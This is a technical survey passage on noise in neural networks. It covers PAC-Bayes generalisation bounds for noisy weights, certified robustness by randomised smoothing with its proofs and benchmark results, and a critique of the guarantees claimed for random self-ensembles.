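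$$L \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\frac{1}{2\lambda}}\left[\hat L+\frac{\lambda L_{\max}}{n}\left(\frac{1-r}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2+\ln\frac1\delta\right)\right].$$

Here $\hat L$ and $L$ are the average noisy losses on training and unseen data, and $L_{\max}$ is the cap on the loss. The user must fix $r$ and $\lambda > 1/2$ before seeing the data.

A dropout rate of one half halves the description cost. Suppose $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ is 2,000, $n$ is 60,000, $\lambda$ is 2 and $\delta$ is 5%. If the training error is 2% with and without dropout, dropout lowers the limit from 7.1% to 4.9%. If dropout raises the training error to more than 3.7%, the advantage disappears. As the rate approaches 1, the cost vanishes but the network can hardly make correct predictions. (McAllester attaches this warning to very small rates, which must be a slip.)

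The bound does not cover ordinary dropout, which drops whole units and adds no Gaussian noise to the weights it keeps. Without that noise, the kept weights have exact values, so their KL divergence from a Gaussian reference is infinite. McAllester reports no experiments with the bound.

This bound belongs to a family that goes back to the mathematician Olivier Catoni. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) compares several such bounds on language models that grade answers, and finds that a generalised Catoni bound is the tightest. Two bounds with a simple square-root allowance were looser by about 1.5 percentage points on average, and two others by about 6.9.

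### Bounds and measured errors

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, obtained the first nonvacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for networks with far more weights than training examples. They trained networks on 55,000 MNIST images to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They then gave every weight its own noise level and adjusted the weights and noise levels together to minimise a PAC-Bayes bound. They centred the reference distribution on the random initial weights.

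The noise raised the training error from almost zero to between 2.7% and 2.9%, but it allowed the 471,000 weights of the network with the smallest bound to be described in only 5,144 nats, or about 0.011 nats per weight. Across six networks, the bounds ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%, while the noisy networks' test errors were between 3.2% and 3.5%. When the training labels were random, the bound was 135%, which is vacuous, as it should be when the test error is about 50%.

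Later work narrowed the gap mostly by changing the reference distribution. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues train a network on part of the data, centre the reference on the resulting weights, and compute the bound on the remaining examples. The bound's penalty for moving away from the reference is then small because the final weights hardly move. *PAC-Bayes with Backprop* (2019), an earlier preprint, reported initial CIFAR-10 bounds three times as large as the measured error, and the later bounds were much closer to it.

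The table gives single-draw error rates on test images, except where marked.

| Source | Data and network | Centre of the reference distribution | Measured error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | MNIST, two labels | Random weights | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | MNIST, convolutional | Random weights | 5.1% | 21.7% |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | MNIST, convolutional | Trained on 50% of the data | 1.04% | 1.55% |
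| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 15 layers | Trained on 70% | 14.8% | 16.7% |
| García-Pérez and colleagues | MNIST, fully connected | Random weights | 16.3% | 33.5% |
| García-Pérez and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 9,946 weights | Random weights | 58.7% (training) | 73.8% |
| Bazinet and colleagues | MNIST, convolutional | Trained on 20% | 0.82% | 2.28% |
| Bazinet and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Trained on 60% or 70% | 11.3% | 14.0% |

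In *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025) deliberately used only data-free references. They derived tighter formulas and better training objectives, but after they tuned the weight on the description cost in each objective, all three objectives they compared reached the same 31.5% on MNIST. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had already reached 31.6% with the same type of network. On CIFAR-10, only small networks gave non-vacuous bounds.

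They leave out trained references because, on harder tasks, using one amounts to an ordinary split into training and test data. The MNIST row with a bound of 1.55% supports this. The description cost was only about 0.0001 nats per example, and the final noisy network had the same test error as the reference network. Its error on the data used for the bound was 1.27%. For a model that had never seen those 30,000 images but had the same error rate on them, the exact binomial limit at 97.5% confidence would be about 1.4%.

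PAC-Bayes bounds are more useful when data are scarce and setting some aside would harm the model. *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks* (2021) finds that, on small data sets, they give significantly tighter limits than held-out tests. But the method needs much more computation. With tens of thousands of labelled examples, a held-out test is usually simpler and at least as tight.

### From random models to the final predictor

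A PAC-Bayes bound limits the average error of networks drawn at random from $Q$, which is the single-draw error rate. The limit for a vote among these networks is twice as high. On MNIST, it rises from 1.55% to 3.1%, while Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues measured an error of 1.04% for votes over 100 draws. On CIFAR-10, the limit for a vote is 33.3%, while the measured error was 14.8%.

The averaged predictor needs a bound on log-loss instead of errors. For the same MNIST network, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues certify a capped log-loss of at most 0.0078 when rescaled to the range from 0 to 1, or 0.090 nats before rescaling. Dividing the value in nats by $\ln 2$ gives a limit of about 13% on the averaged predictor's error rate, more than four times the limit for the vote.

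Controlling the noise-free network's error requires a further argument, and Dziugaite and Roy leave this as an open question. One argument is that the noise-free network can err only if the noisy network errs or the two disagree, so its error rate is at most the noisy network's error rate plus their rate of disagreement. Measuring the disagreement requires only unlabelled data, which are often cheaper to collect than labelled data.

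Bazinet and colleagues use this step to bound the error of separately trained, noise-free networks through the noisy ones in the table. The bounds were 4.83% on MNIST and 28.13% on CIFAR-10, while the noise-free networks' measured errors were 0.50% and 5.84%. Replacing the noisy network with one trained on a random part of the data and tested on the rest tightened the bounds to 1.79% and 17.36%.

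Göring and colleagues bound a network's error without adding noise to its weights. They train extra copies of the network, each with a fifth of the data left out, and test a nearest-neighbour classifier on the left-out examples using each copy's internal signals. They then add the classifier's error rate, its rate of disagreement with the copy, and the copy's rate of disagreement with the full network, with an allowance for limited data in each term. For a noise-free ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, this gives an upper bound of 12.4%, while the measured error is 4.3%. Counting the network's errors on 10,000 labelled test images would give a bound of about 4.6%.

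### Why input noise gets no discount

Noise that enters only through the inputs leaves the stored weights fixed. $Q$ then puts all its probability on a single set of weights, and its description cost under a Gaussian reference is infinite, exactly as for a network without noise. (Input noise is equivalent to a random shift of the first layer's biases, but all the other weights stay fixed, so the cost is still infinite.)

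A reference distribution over finite-precision weights avoids the infinity. McAllester's tutorial includes such a bound, where a weight stored in $b$ bits adds $b\ln 2$ nats to the complexity term if all values are equally likely in advance. A million 32-bit weights then add about 22 million nats. Compressing the network can lower that total, but input noise doesn't lower it directly.

Input noise can still improve accuracy on new data, and a PAC-Bayes bound can include it by averaging each example's loss over the noisy inputs. This changes the training loss in the bound but not the description length. The user must also add noise to the weights to reduce the description length.

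Random inputs during training make the final weights random, since another run would end with different weights. Dupuis and colleagues derive PAC-Bayes bounds for the distribution of weights that random training steps produce. However, these bounds average over training runs, so they don't let us treat one finished model's input noise as weight noise. For that model, a held-out test gives a bound with no description-length term.

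## Certifying predictions with randomised smoothing

Bounds for unseen data assume that new inputs come from the same source as the old ones, and an adversary who alters an input breaks that assumption. Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for one input at a time. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input and takes a majority vote over the model's predictions. If a large enough share of the predictions agree, no change to the input smaller than a certain size, called the certified radius, can alter the result. This holds however the model was trained. Training with noise helps because it makes the predictions on noisy copies agree, and a low loss on noisy copies of an input implies a minimum certified radius for that input.

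### The certificate

Let $f$ be any classifier that returns a single label. The *smoothed classifier* $g$ adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every entry of the input and returns the label that wins the largest share of draws:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big).$$

It is the vote predictor with Gaussian input noise. Earlier defences had also combined noisy runs, some of them without any proof. Cohen and colleagues prove that if a label wins a share $p$ above one half at $x$, then $g$ returns that label for every altered input $x+\delta$ with

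$$\lVert\delta\rVert < R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is the ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes. $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below $t$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse.

| Winning share $p$ | Certified radius $R$ |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | $0.25\sigma$ |
| 0.75 | $0.67\sigma$ |
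| 0.9 | $1.28\sigma$ |
| 0.99 | $2.33\sigma$ |
| 0.999 | $3.09\sigma$ |

The proof finds the smallest share of votes that the winning label could have after the adversary moves the input to $x+\delta$. Let $A$ be the set of inputs to which $f$ gives that label. All we know about $A$ is that it contains a share $p$ of the draws around $x$. Compare it with the half-space

$$H = \{z : \delta^\top(z-x) \le \sigma\lVert\delta\rVert\,\Phi^{-1}(p)\},$$

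whose flat boundary is at right angles to $\delta$. The noise along the direction of $\delta$ is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, so $H$ also contains a share $p$ of the draws around $x$.

Moving the input makes some noisy inputs more likely and others less. At a point $z$, the new density divided by the old one is

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\delta^\top(z-x)}{\sigma^2}-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

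This ratio rises steadily in the direction of $\delta$, so for some number $t$ it is at most $t$ inside $H$ and above $t$ outside. Write $P$ for probabilities around $x$ and $P'$ for probabilities around $x+\delta$. Since $A$ and $H$ have the same probability around $x$, so do the parts they don't share, and therefore

$$P'(A\setminus H) \;\ge\; t\,P(A\setminus H) \;=\; t\,P(H\setminus A) \;\ge\; P'(H\setminus A).$$

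Adding the part they do share gives $P'(A) \ge P'(H)$. The half-space is thus the worst case, and its share of the votes around the altered input is

$$P'(H) = \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right).$$

This is above one half exactly when $\lVert\delta\rVert < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, and a label with more than half of the votes always wins.

With more than two labels, a label can win with less than half of the votes, and the two-class formula then gives nothing. Cohen and colleagues also prove a version that uses the runner-up's share $p_B$:

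$$R = \frac\sigma2\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

If the winner has 45% of the votes and the runner-up 10%, the radius is $0.58\sigma$. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that this version helps most at high noise levels, where the votes are more spread out. Cohen and colleagues found that the remaining votes usually go to a single runner-up, so they use the simpler formula.

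### What "tight" means

The radius is the largest provable from $p$ and $\sigma$ alone. For any longer change $\delta$, the half-space classifier from the proof has the same winning share at $x$ but a different vote at $x+\delta$. Earlier proofs, based on differential privacy and information theory, gave smaller radii for the same share.

A particular network's prediction can be stable well beyond its certified radius. Take a single-number input, $\sigma=1$, and a classifier that outputs "no" between −0.613 and 0.613 and "yes" everywhere else. At 0, 54% of draws give "yes", so the certified radius is only 0.1. But the majority vote is "yes" for every input, because the "no" interval contains the most noise when it is centred on the input, and even then it contains only 46%. Cohen and colleagues use this construction to show that the certified radius can be arbitrarily small for a vote that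 never changes. For a linear classifier with two labels, however, the certified radius is exactly the distance to the boundary.

The certificate guarantees only that the vote is stable, so a wrong vote can still have a large radius. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, which counts only correct votes.

### What noisy training contributes

The theorem assumes nothing about $f$, but the radius is useful only if $f$ gives consistent answers under noise. Ordinary networks don't, because their training data contain almost nothing like a noisy image. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) compares networks trained with and without noise at $\sigma=0.5$. Training with noise raised the vote's accuracy from 8.4% to 63.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 0.4% to 56.5% on ImageNet.

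*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) fine-tunes a language model on one clean and two noisy copies of each network traffic record. This training is meant only to make the model stable enough to give an answer, and it does not affect the set of changes that the certificate covers.

Cohen and colleagues train on the noisy log-loss at the same $\sigma$ that they use for prediction, although other levels sometimes suit a vote better. They justify the loss with an argument in two steps. The ideal objective would be minus the logarithm of the true label's share of votes. Written as losses, their argument is

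$$-\ln\Pr\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=y\big) \;\approx\; -\ln\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[p(y\mid x,\varepsilon)\big] \;\le\; J(x,y).$$

The second step is Jensen's inequality and always holds. The first step approximates a hard choice, which counts 1 if the true label ranks first and 0 otherwise, by the true label's softmax probability. This approximation can be badly wrong in either direction. If every draw gives the true label a probability of 0.49 and a wrong label 0.51, the middle quantity is 0.713 nats, but the true label gets no votes and the quantity on the left is infinite. If the two probabilities are swapped, the true label gets every vote and the quantity on the left is zero. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect noisy training to help, but it doesn't prove that a low $J$ gives the true label a high share of votes.

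### From loss to radius

A rigorous link exists, and it uses the fact that each wrong draw costs at least $\ln 2$ nats. On one input, at most a fraction $J(x,y)/\ln 2$ of draws can be wrong, so the true label's share is at least one minus this fraction, and

$$R \;\ge\; \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{J(x,y)}{\ln 2}\right).$$

If the expected loss on an input is 0.1 nats, at least 85.6% of the noisy predictions are correct and the certified radius is at least $1.06\sigma$. The bound gives no radius once the loss reaches 0.347 nats, half of $\ln 2$.

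The averaged predictor has a certificate too. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks with provable limits on how fast their outputs change, restates the theorem in a more general form. If a function with values between 0 and 1 is averaged over Gaussian noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is applied to the average, then moving the input a distance $r$ changes the result by at most $r/\sigma$. Applying this to the votes for each label gives a second proof of the earlier certificate. It also applies to the probability of a label, and shows that an averaged predictor with mean probability $m$ above one half keeps its answer within a distance $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(m)$ of the input. By Jensen's inequality, $m$ is at least $e^{-J(x,y)}$, so a loss of 0.1 nats gives a mean probability of at least 0.905 and a radius of at least $1.31\sigma$.

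Markov's inequality extends both results to a whole data set. The table shows the largest possible share of examples without a correct certificate at each radius when $J$ is 0.05 nats.

| Radius | Vote predictor | Averaged predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4% | 7.2% |
| $0.5\sigma$ | 23.4% | 13.6% |
| $\sigma$ | 45.5% | 28.9% |
| $1.5\sigma$ | 108% (vacuous) | 72.3% |

The formula is $J/\big(\ln 2\cdot\Phi(-r/\sigma)\big)$ for the vote and $J/\big(-\ln\Phi(r/\sigma)\big)$ for the averaged predictor. Both apply only to the examples used to compute $J$.

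In practice, programs count votes instead of using the loss. Computing $J(x,y)$ requires the true label, which nobody has at prediction time. A finite number of draws also can't put a firm limit on an uncapped log-loss, though it can on a share of votes. The loss also understates the radius of a model that is consistently right without being certain. If every draw gives the true label a probability of 0.9, the loss guarantees a radius of only $1.03\sigma$ for the vote and $1.28\sigma$ for the averaged predictor. But the vote's real radius has no limit, because the true label wins every draw.

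### Predicting and certifying with a finite number of draws

No program can compute the exact shares for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues give two sampling procedures. Each has a chance $\alpha$ of giving a false result, and they set $\alpha$ to 0.1%.

To predict, the program classifies $n$ noisy copies of the input and takes the two most common labels. It then tests whether their counts could plausibly come from tosses of a fair coin. If so, it abstains; otherwise it returns the more common label. When 100 copies are split between two labels, the more common one needs at least 67 to be returned.

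To certify, the program needs a lower limit on the winning share as well as a label:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and pick the most common label.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often that label appears.
3. Compute the binomial lower limit on the label's true share, at 99.9% confidence.
4. If the limit is above one half, return the label and the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{limit})$. Otherwise abstain.

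The separate first batch keeps the limit valid, because choosing the label and estimating its share from the same draws would favour labels that did well by chance. A bad choice in step 1 usually leads to an abstention, not a false certificate.

The number of draws limits the radius even for a perfect classifier. If all $n$ draws agree, the 99.9% lower limit on the share is $0.001^{1/n}$.

| Draws | Radius if all agree | Radius if 99% agree |
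|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1.50\sigma$ | $1.35\sigma$ |
| 1,000 | $2.46\sigma$ | $1.98\sigma$ |
| 10,000 | $3.20\sigma$ | $2.21\sigma$ |
| 100,000 | $3.81\sigma$ | $2.29\sigma$ |
| Unlimited | Infinite | $2.33\sigma$ |

Most of the benefit of 100,000 draws therefore goes to inputs on which the model almost never errs.

An adversary can still make the prediction program abstain often by moving an input almost to the edge of the certified radius, where the winning share can be close to one half. A user can calculate the remaining margin with the formula for $P'(H)$. With $\sigma=0.25$ and a winning share of 99%, the radius is 0.58, and a change of length 0.3 leaves the label with at least 87% of the votes, so prediction with 100 draws would rarely abstain.

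### Results and costs

The table gives the certified accuracies that Cohen and colleagues measured with 100,000 draws per image. The accuracy column is the vote's accuracy on unaltered images.

| Data set | $\sigma$ | Accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% |
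| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 77% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 66% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 47% | 34% | 22% | 14% |

More noise allows larger radii to be certified but lowers the accuracy. The zeros at $\sigma=0.25$ occur because the largest certifiable radius is $3.81\sigma$, or about 0.95.

Each certificate took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, using one graphics card from 2018. Cohen and colleagues therefore certified only 500 ImageNet images for each noise level, which takes about 15 hours. Prediction alone is much faster, taking 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image with 100 draws at $\sigma=0.25$.

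| Draws per prediction | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

With 100 draws, the program abstained mostly on images that the full vote misclassifies, so the extra draws add little accuracy.

### Training for a larger certified radius

Noisy training lowers the average loss over noise draws at the original input. Several later methods target the votes near that input more directly, trying to raise $p$ without changing the theorem.

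*SmoothAdv*, from Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, looks for the nearby input that most harms the averaged predictor and then trains on noisy copies of that input. To find it, the program takes several steps that increase

$$-\ln\Big(\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m p(y\mid x',\varepsilon_i)\Big)$$

while keeping $x'$ within a set distance of $x$. It uses between one and eight noise draws and reuses them in the training update.

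The logarithm has to be taken after the average, because an attack that increases $J(x',y)$ instead can succeed by making the predictions on a few noise draws badly wrong while the averaged predictor stays right. Cohen and colleagues had tried an attack of that kind and found it ineffective. Salman and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial training, which attacks the network without noise, gives noticeably worse certificates. Choosing the best model for each radius, they raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 49% to 56% on ImageNet and from 43% to 58% on CIFAR-10.

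Searching for harmful inputs makes training slow. *MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) avoids this search by including the radius in the loss. An example fails at radius $r$ if the vote is wrong, or if the vote is right but the example's radius is smaller than $r$, and the loss has one term for each failure. The first is the log-loss of the averaged predictor. The second applies only to examples that the model gets right and increases in proportion to how far the radius falls short of a target. Vote counts give no useful gradient, because a tiny change in the weights usually changes no votes, so MACER computes the radius from averaged probabilities. On ImageNet, it took 39% less training time than adversarial training.

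*Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) keeps ordinary noisy training and adds a penalty when predictions differ between noise draws. $J$ already contains such a penalty, the Jensen gap, so this method increases its weight. These differences weaken certificates even where they would improve the averaged predictor, because they lower the winning class's share of the draws.

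Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues showed that the classifier doesn't need to be trained with noise. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), they place a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, in front of an ordinary classifier. As *Beyond Classification* (2025) describes, the program adds Gaussian noise to the image, rescales the result to match the diffusion stage with the same noise level, removes the noise in one pass, and classifies the cleaned image. The theorem holds for any $f$, so it covers the denoiser and classifier together.

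With existing models and no retraining, this pipeline certified 71% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, 14 percentage points above the previous best. Part of the gain comes from a better classifier, which is right on 88.6% of clean ImageNet images according to *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025). The denoiser, rather than the classifier, is trained with noise. *DiffSmooth* (2023) combines denoising with classifiers trained for smoothing, and reports higher certified accuracy than eight other methods.

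### Average certified radius is a misleading score

Many papers compare training methods by the *average certified radius*, which counts each wrong answer as a radius of zero. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) shows that a useless classifier can have an arbitrarily high score. One that always returns the same label is right on every input with that label, and only the number of noise samples limits its certified radius on those inputs.

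They compare this constant classifier with one that is right on 90% of draws for every input, using two equally common labels and $\sigma=1$. The constant classifier scores higher with 50 draws, 0.565 to 0.544, but slightly lower with 100, 0.750 to 0.756. It scores higher again with 200 draws, 0.913 to 0.909, and stays ahead with more.

The score favours easy inputs because the radius grows fastest when $p$ is close to 1. Raising $p$ from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much to the average as raising it from 0 to about 0.76. Training methods have shifted towards easy inputs as a result. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 at $\sigma=0.5$. The last row shows results from Sun and colleagues, who deliberately discarded hard examples during training, gave easy ones more weight and searched for harmful noise draws.

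| Training method | Average radius | Accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary noisy training | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| MACER | 0.680 | 64.7% | 49.5% | 34.0% | 19.2% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.684 | 65.3% | 49.9% | 33.7% | 19.5% |
| Consistency | 0.716 | 64.1% | 50.3% | 35.9% | 22.6% |
| Focus on easy examples | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

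Ordinary noisy training has the lowest average radius but the highest accuracy. The other methods do better at larger radii, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, but worse on images whose winning share was already low. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting either the best certified accuracy at each radius over all noise levels, or the whole distribution of $p$ over the test set. That distribution doesn't depend on how many draws the certificates use, provided there are enough to estimate $p$ well.

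### Dimension and other kinds of change

The formula for the radius doesn't contain the number of pixels, but the noise a classifier can tolerate may depend on that number. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, an image has twice the width and height, so averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise. The classifier can then tolerate twice the $\sigma$ at the same $p$, which doubles the radius. Mohapatra and colleagues show that the largest certified radius shrinks if a label's region keeps its size as the dimension grows. For a given region, raising $\sigma$ first increases the radius and then reduces it to zero.

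Dimension matters more when the adversary may change every pixel by up to a small amount $\eta$. In an image of $d$ numbers, such a change can have a total length of $\eta\sqrt d$, so a certified radius of $R$ covers only $\eta = R/\sqrt d$. With pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1, a radius of 0.5 protects a CIFAR-10 image against changes of about 2.3/255 per pixel, but a 224-by-224 ImageNet image against only about 0.33/255, which is less than the smallest change an ordinary image file can store. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) nonetheless counts this conversion among the best certificates available for this kind of attack. Avrim Blum and colleagues argued in 2020 that randomised smoothing might be unable to do much better for high-dimensional images, whatever the noise distribution.

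Other kinds of noise work well when the limit is on the sum of the absolute changes. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, smoothing with uniform noise, also used in training, certified 69.8% of CIFAR-10 images at a total change of 0.5 and 29.2% at 3.0.

### Cheaper certificates in 2025 and 2026

Some methods need less computation without weakening the guarantee. A program can use fewer draws on easy inputs or reuse results across related classifiers, two approaches that *RRISE* (2026) reviews. It can also use confidence limits that remain valid when it stops early. In tests by Lin and colleagues, one such method took 24.9 seconds per ImageNet image instead of 123.5 and certified 45.6% of images at radius 0.5, compared with 45.4% for the standard procedure.

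Other methods predict the radius instead of measuring it. *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) trains a second network to do this, but its predictions were too high on 19% to 23% of test images, so they aren't certificates.

The method of Lin and colleagues has a similar problem. It treats the network as linear around the clean input to approximate the distribution of the network's noisy outputs, then draws samples from the approximation. This takes 10.8 seconds per ImageNet image and makes certification up to 494 times faster on small devices. The binomial limit accounts for the random sampling but not for errors in the approximation. On CIFAR-10 at $\sigma=0.5$, the method reports a certified accuracy of 83.4% at radius 0.25 for a network trained without noise. But votes over real noisy predictions from networks trained without noise were right on only 8.4% of images, and certified accuracy can't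 exceed the accuracy of the vote. The reported radii therefore don't apply to the smoothed classifier.

The strongest method in their comparison that samples real noise is UCAN (Hong and colleagues, 2025). At radius 0.5 it certified 78.4% of CIFAR-10 images and 58.9% of ImageNet images. But UCAN uses different amounts of noise for different parts of the input, which certifies a stretched region instead of a ball, so its radii may not be directly comparable with those of the other methods. Its ImageNet figure is also below the 71% that Carlini and colleagues reached in 2022, though they were not restricted to $\sigma=0.5$.

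Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, accept a weaker guarantee in exchange for much less computation. Their program approves a prediction if it passes a quick test, such as whether the model's confidence on one noisy copy is above a threshold. It sets the threshold using unlabelled clean examples, so that on average at most 5% of future inputs are both altered enough to change the prediction and wrongly approved. The half-space formula converts a limit on clean inputs into one on altered inputs. For changes of up to 0.14 at $\sigma=0.5$, the simplest version targets at most 2.7% on clean inputs, which guarantees at most 5% on altered ones.

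| Method on ImageNet, radius 0.14 | Inputs approved | Model runs for the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | 70.1% | 1,950 |
| Quick test alone | 56.1% | 1 |
| Quick test, then smoothing if it fails | 72.4% | 779 |

Choosing the label takes another 50 runs in each case. The 5% limit is an average over inputs, so the errors could all fall on one class or one type of image. A user who needs assurance about a particular input still needs the full certificate.

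Networks with a built-in limit on how fast their outputs can change can be certified without sampling. One run gives a certificate with no chance of failure, whereas smoothing typically allows a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales networks with this limit to a billion parameters and argues that even a 0.1% chance is unacceptable in security-critical uses. On ImageNet at radius 0.14, Zargarbashi and colleagues list a certified accuracy of 35.0% for a 2023 network of this kind and 56.1% for randomised smoothing, though the two use different architectures.

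## Checking a published guarantee: random self-ensembles

A random self-ensemble is an image classifier with noise in many of its layers, designed to resist altered images. In *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2017) argue that training with the noise minimises an upper bound on the ensemble's loss and so ensures good predictions. Their central inequality is correct, but they end up bounding the ensemble's confidence instead of its loss. Their argument also doesn't cover altered images, for which the evidence is experimental. In later tests, this defence had mixed results and several similar ones gave almost no protection.

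The method adds Gaussian noise before each convolutional layer, which scans its input for local patterns. For the VGG16 network on CIFAR-10, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 at the input, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and 0.1 at the later layers. The method averages its predictions over the same noise distribution used in training, so the Jensen bound applies.

### The chain of inequalities

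Let $m_c(x)$ be the average probability that the noisy networks give to label $c$, and let $\hat y$ be the label with the highest average. With $y$ as the true label, Liu and colleagues argue that

$$J_{\text{train}} \;\approx\; J_{\text{new}} \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[-\ln m_y(x)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[-\ln m_{\hat y}(x)],$$

where the averages run over new images. They then approximate the last quantity by its average over the test set.

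The first inequality is Jensen's and holds for any weights and any data. The approximation before it is the weak point. The paper justifies it with a generalisation bound, which limits how much the loss can differ between training data and new data. But a network can memorise its training images, so it is safer to measure $J$ on held-out ones. The approximation at the end of the chain is much safer, because the test images were not used in training and, with ten labels, $-\ln m_{\hat y}$ always lies between 0 and 2.303 nats.

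The second inequality is also true, since $\hat y$ has the highest average probability by definition. However, it replaces the true label with the predicted one, so the final quantity measures only confidence. Consider two networks with ten labels that give the same probabilities on every draw:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true label | 0.001 | 0.4 |
| Highest probability of any wrong label | 0.99 | 0.067 |
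| $-\ln m_{\hat y}$ (end of the chain) | 0.010 | 0.916 |
| $-\ln m_y$ (one step earlier) | 6.908 | 0.916 |

Network A is always wrong and network B is always right, but A has the lower value at the end of the chain. That value doesn't depend on the labels, so it can't show whether the predictions are correct.

Stopping one step earlier repairs the argument. The averaged predictor's loss on new images is at most $J_{\text{new}}$, so a low $J_{\text{new}}$ rules out network A. Dividing $J_{\text{new}}$ by $\ln 2$ gives an upper bound on the error rate, so guaranteeing 90% accuracy requires $J_{\text{new}}$ to be at most 0.069 nats.

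The word "ensures" is still too strong, because minimising an upper bound doesn't guarantee that the bound is small. Liu and colleagues took a network trained without noise, added noise only at prediction time and averaged over draws. Its accuracy was about 20%, even with no attack. The Jensen bound holds for this network too. An error rate of 80% implies an average loss of at least 0.55 nats, so its $J$ on those images is at least that high. Training with noise helps by lowering $J$, but you have to measure $J$ to know whether it is low enough.

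### The claim about Lipschitz regularisation

Liu and colleagues also argue that noisy training is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on the loss's Lipschitz constant. This constant is the smallest number $\Lambda$ such that moving an input by a distance $r$ changes the loss by at most $\Lambda r$. A small constant would limit how much an adversary can increase the loss by changing the input slightly.

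The paper's argument starts from the second-order expansion for small noise, in which $J$ is approximately the noise-free loss plus $\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\operatorname{tr}H$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the noise. It then assumes that the loss is convex and replaces the trace with the Lipschitz constant. This argument has several gaps.

Noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 moves a CIFAR-10 image a distance of about 11, which is too far to rely on the expansion. Many of the attacks in the same paper move the image by less than 1.

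Deep networks aren't generally convex in their noise either. Without convexity, upward and downward curvature can cancel in the trace. Second derivatives of 100 in one direction and −100 in another add up to zero, although the loss changes quickly in both directions. Even with convexity, the argument shows only that the trace lies between the largest entry of $H$ and $d$ times that entry, where $d$ is the number of noise values, 3,072 for the input alone.

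The most basic problem is that a Lipschitz constant limits slope, whereas the trace measures curvature. The earlier one-number classifier, with a logit of $8x$ for the true label and 0 for the other, has a convex loss, but its slope and curvature behave quite differently:

| Input $x$ | Steepness of the loss | Second derivative |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 16 |
| −1 | 8 | 0.02 |

The loss is twice as steep at −1 as at 0, but the penalty is hundreds of times smaller at −1. $H$ also includes derivatives with respect to noise in the inner layers, and an adversary who can alter only the image doesn't control that noise.

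The trace penalty does support a weaker claim. It contains the squared slope of $\ln p$, so a little input noise can discourage steep changes around the training images. But this is an average effect near those images, while a Lipschitz constant must hold everywhere. *Adv-BNN* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up with the same first author, repeats the Lipschitz explanation for random self-ensembles. It also notes, in discussing another defence, that the loss on CIFAR-10 can remain very steep around test images even when training controls the steepness around training images.

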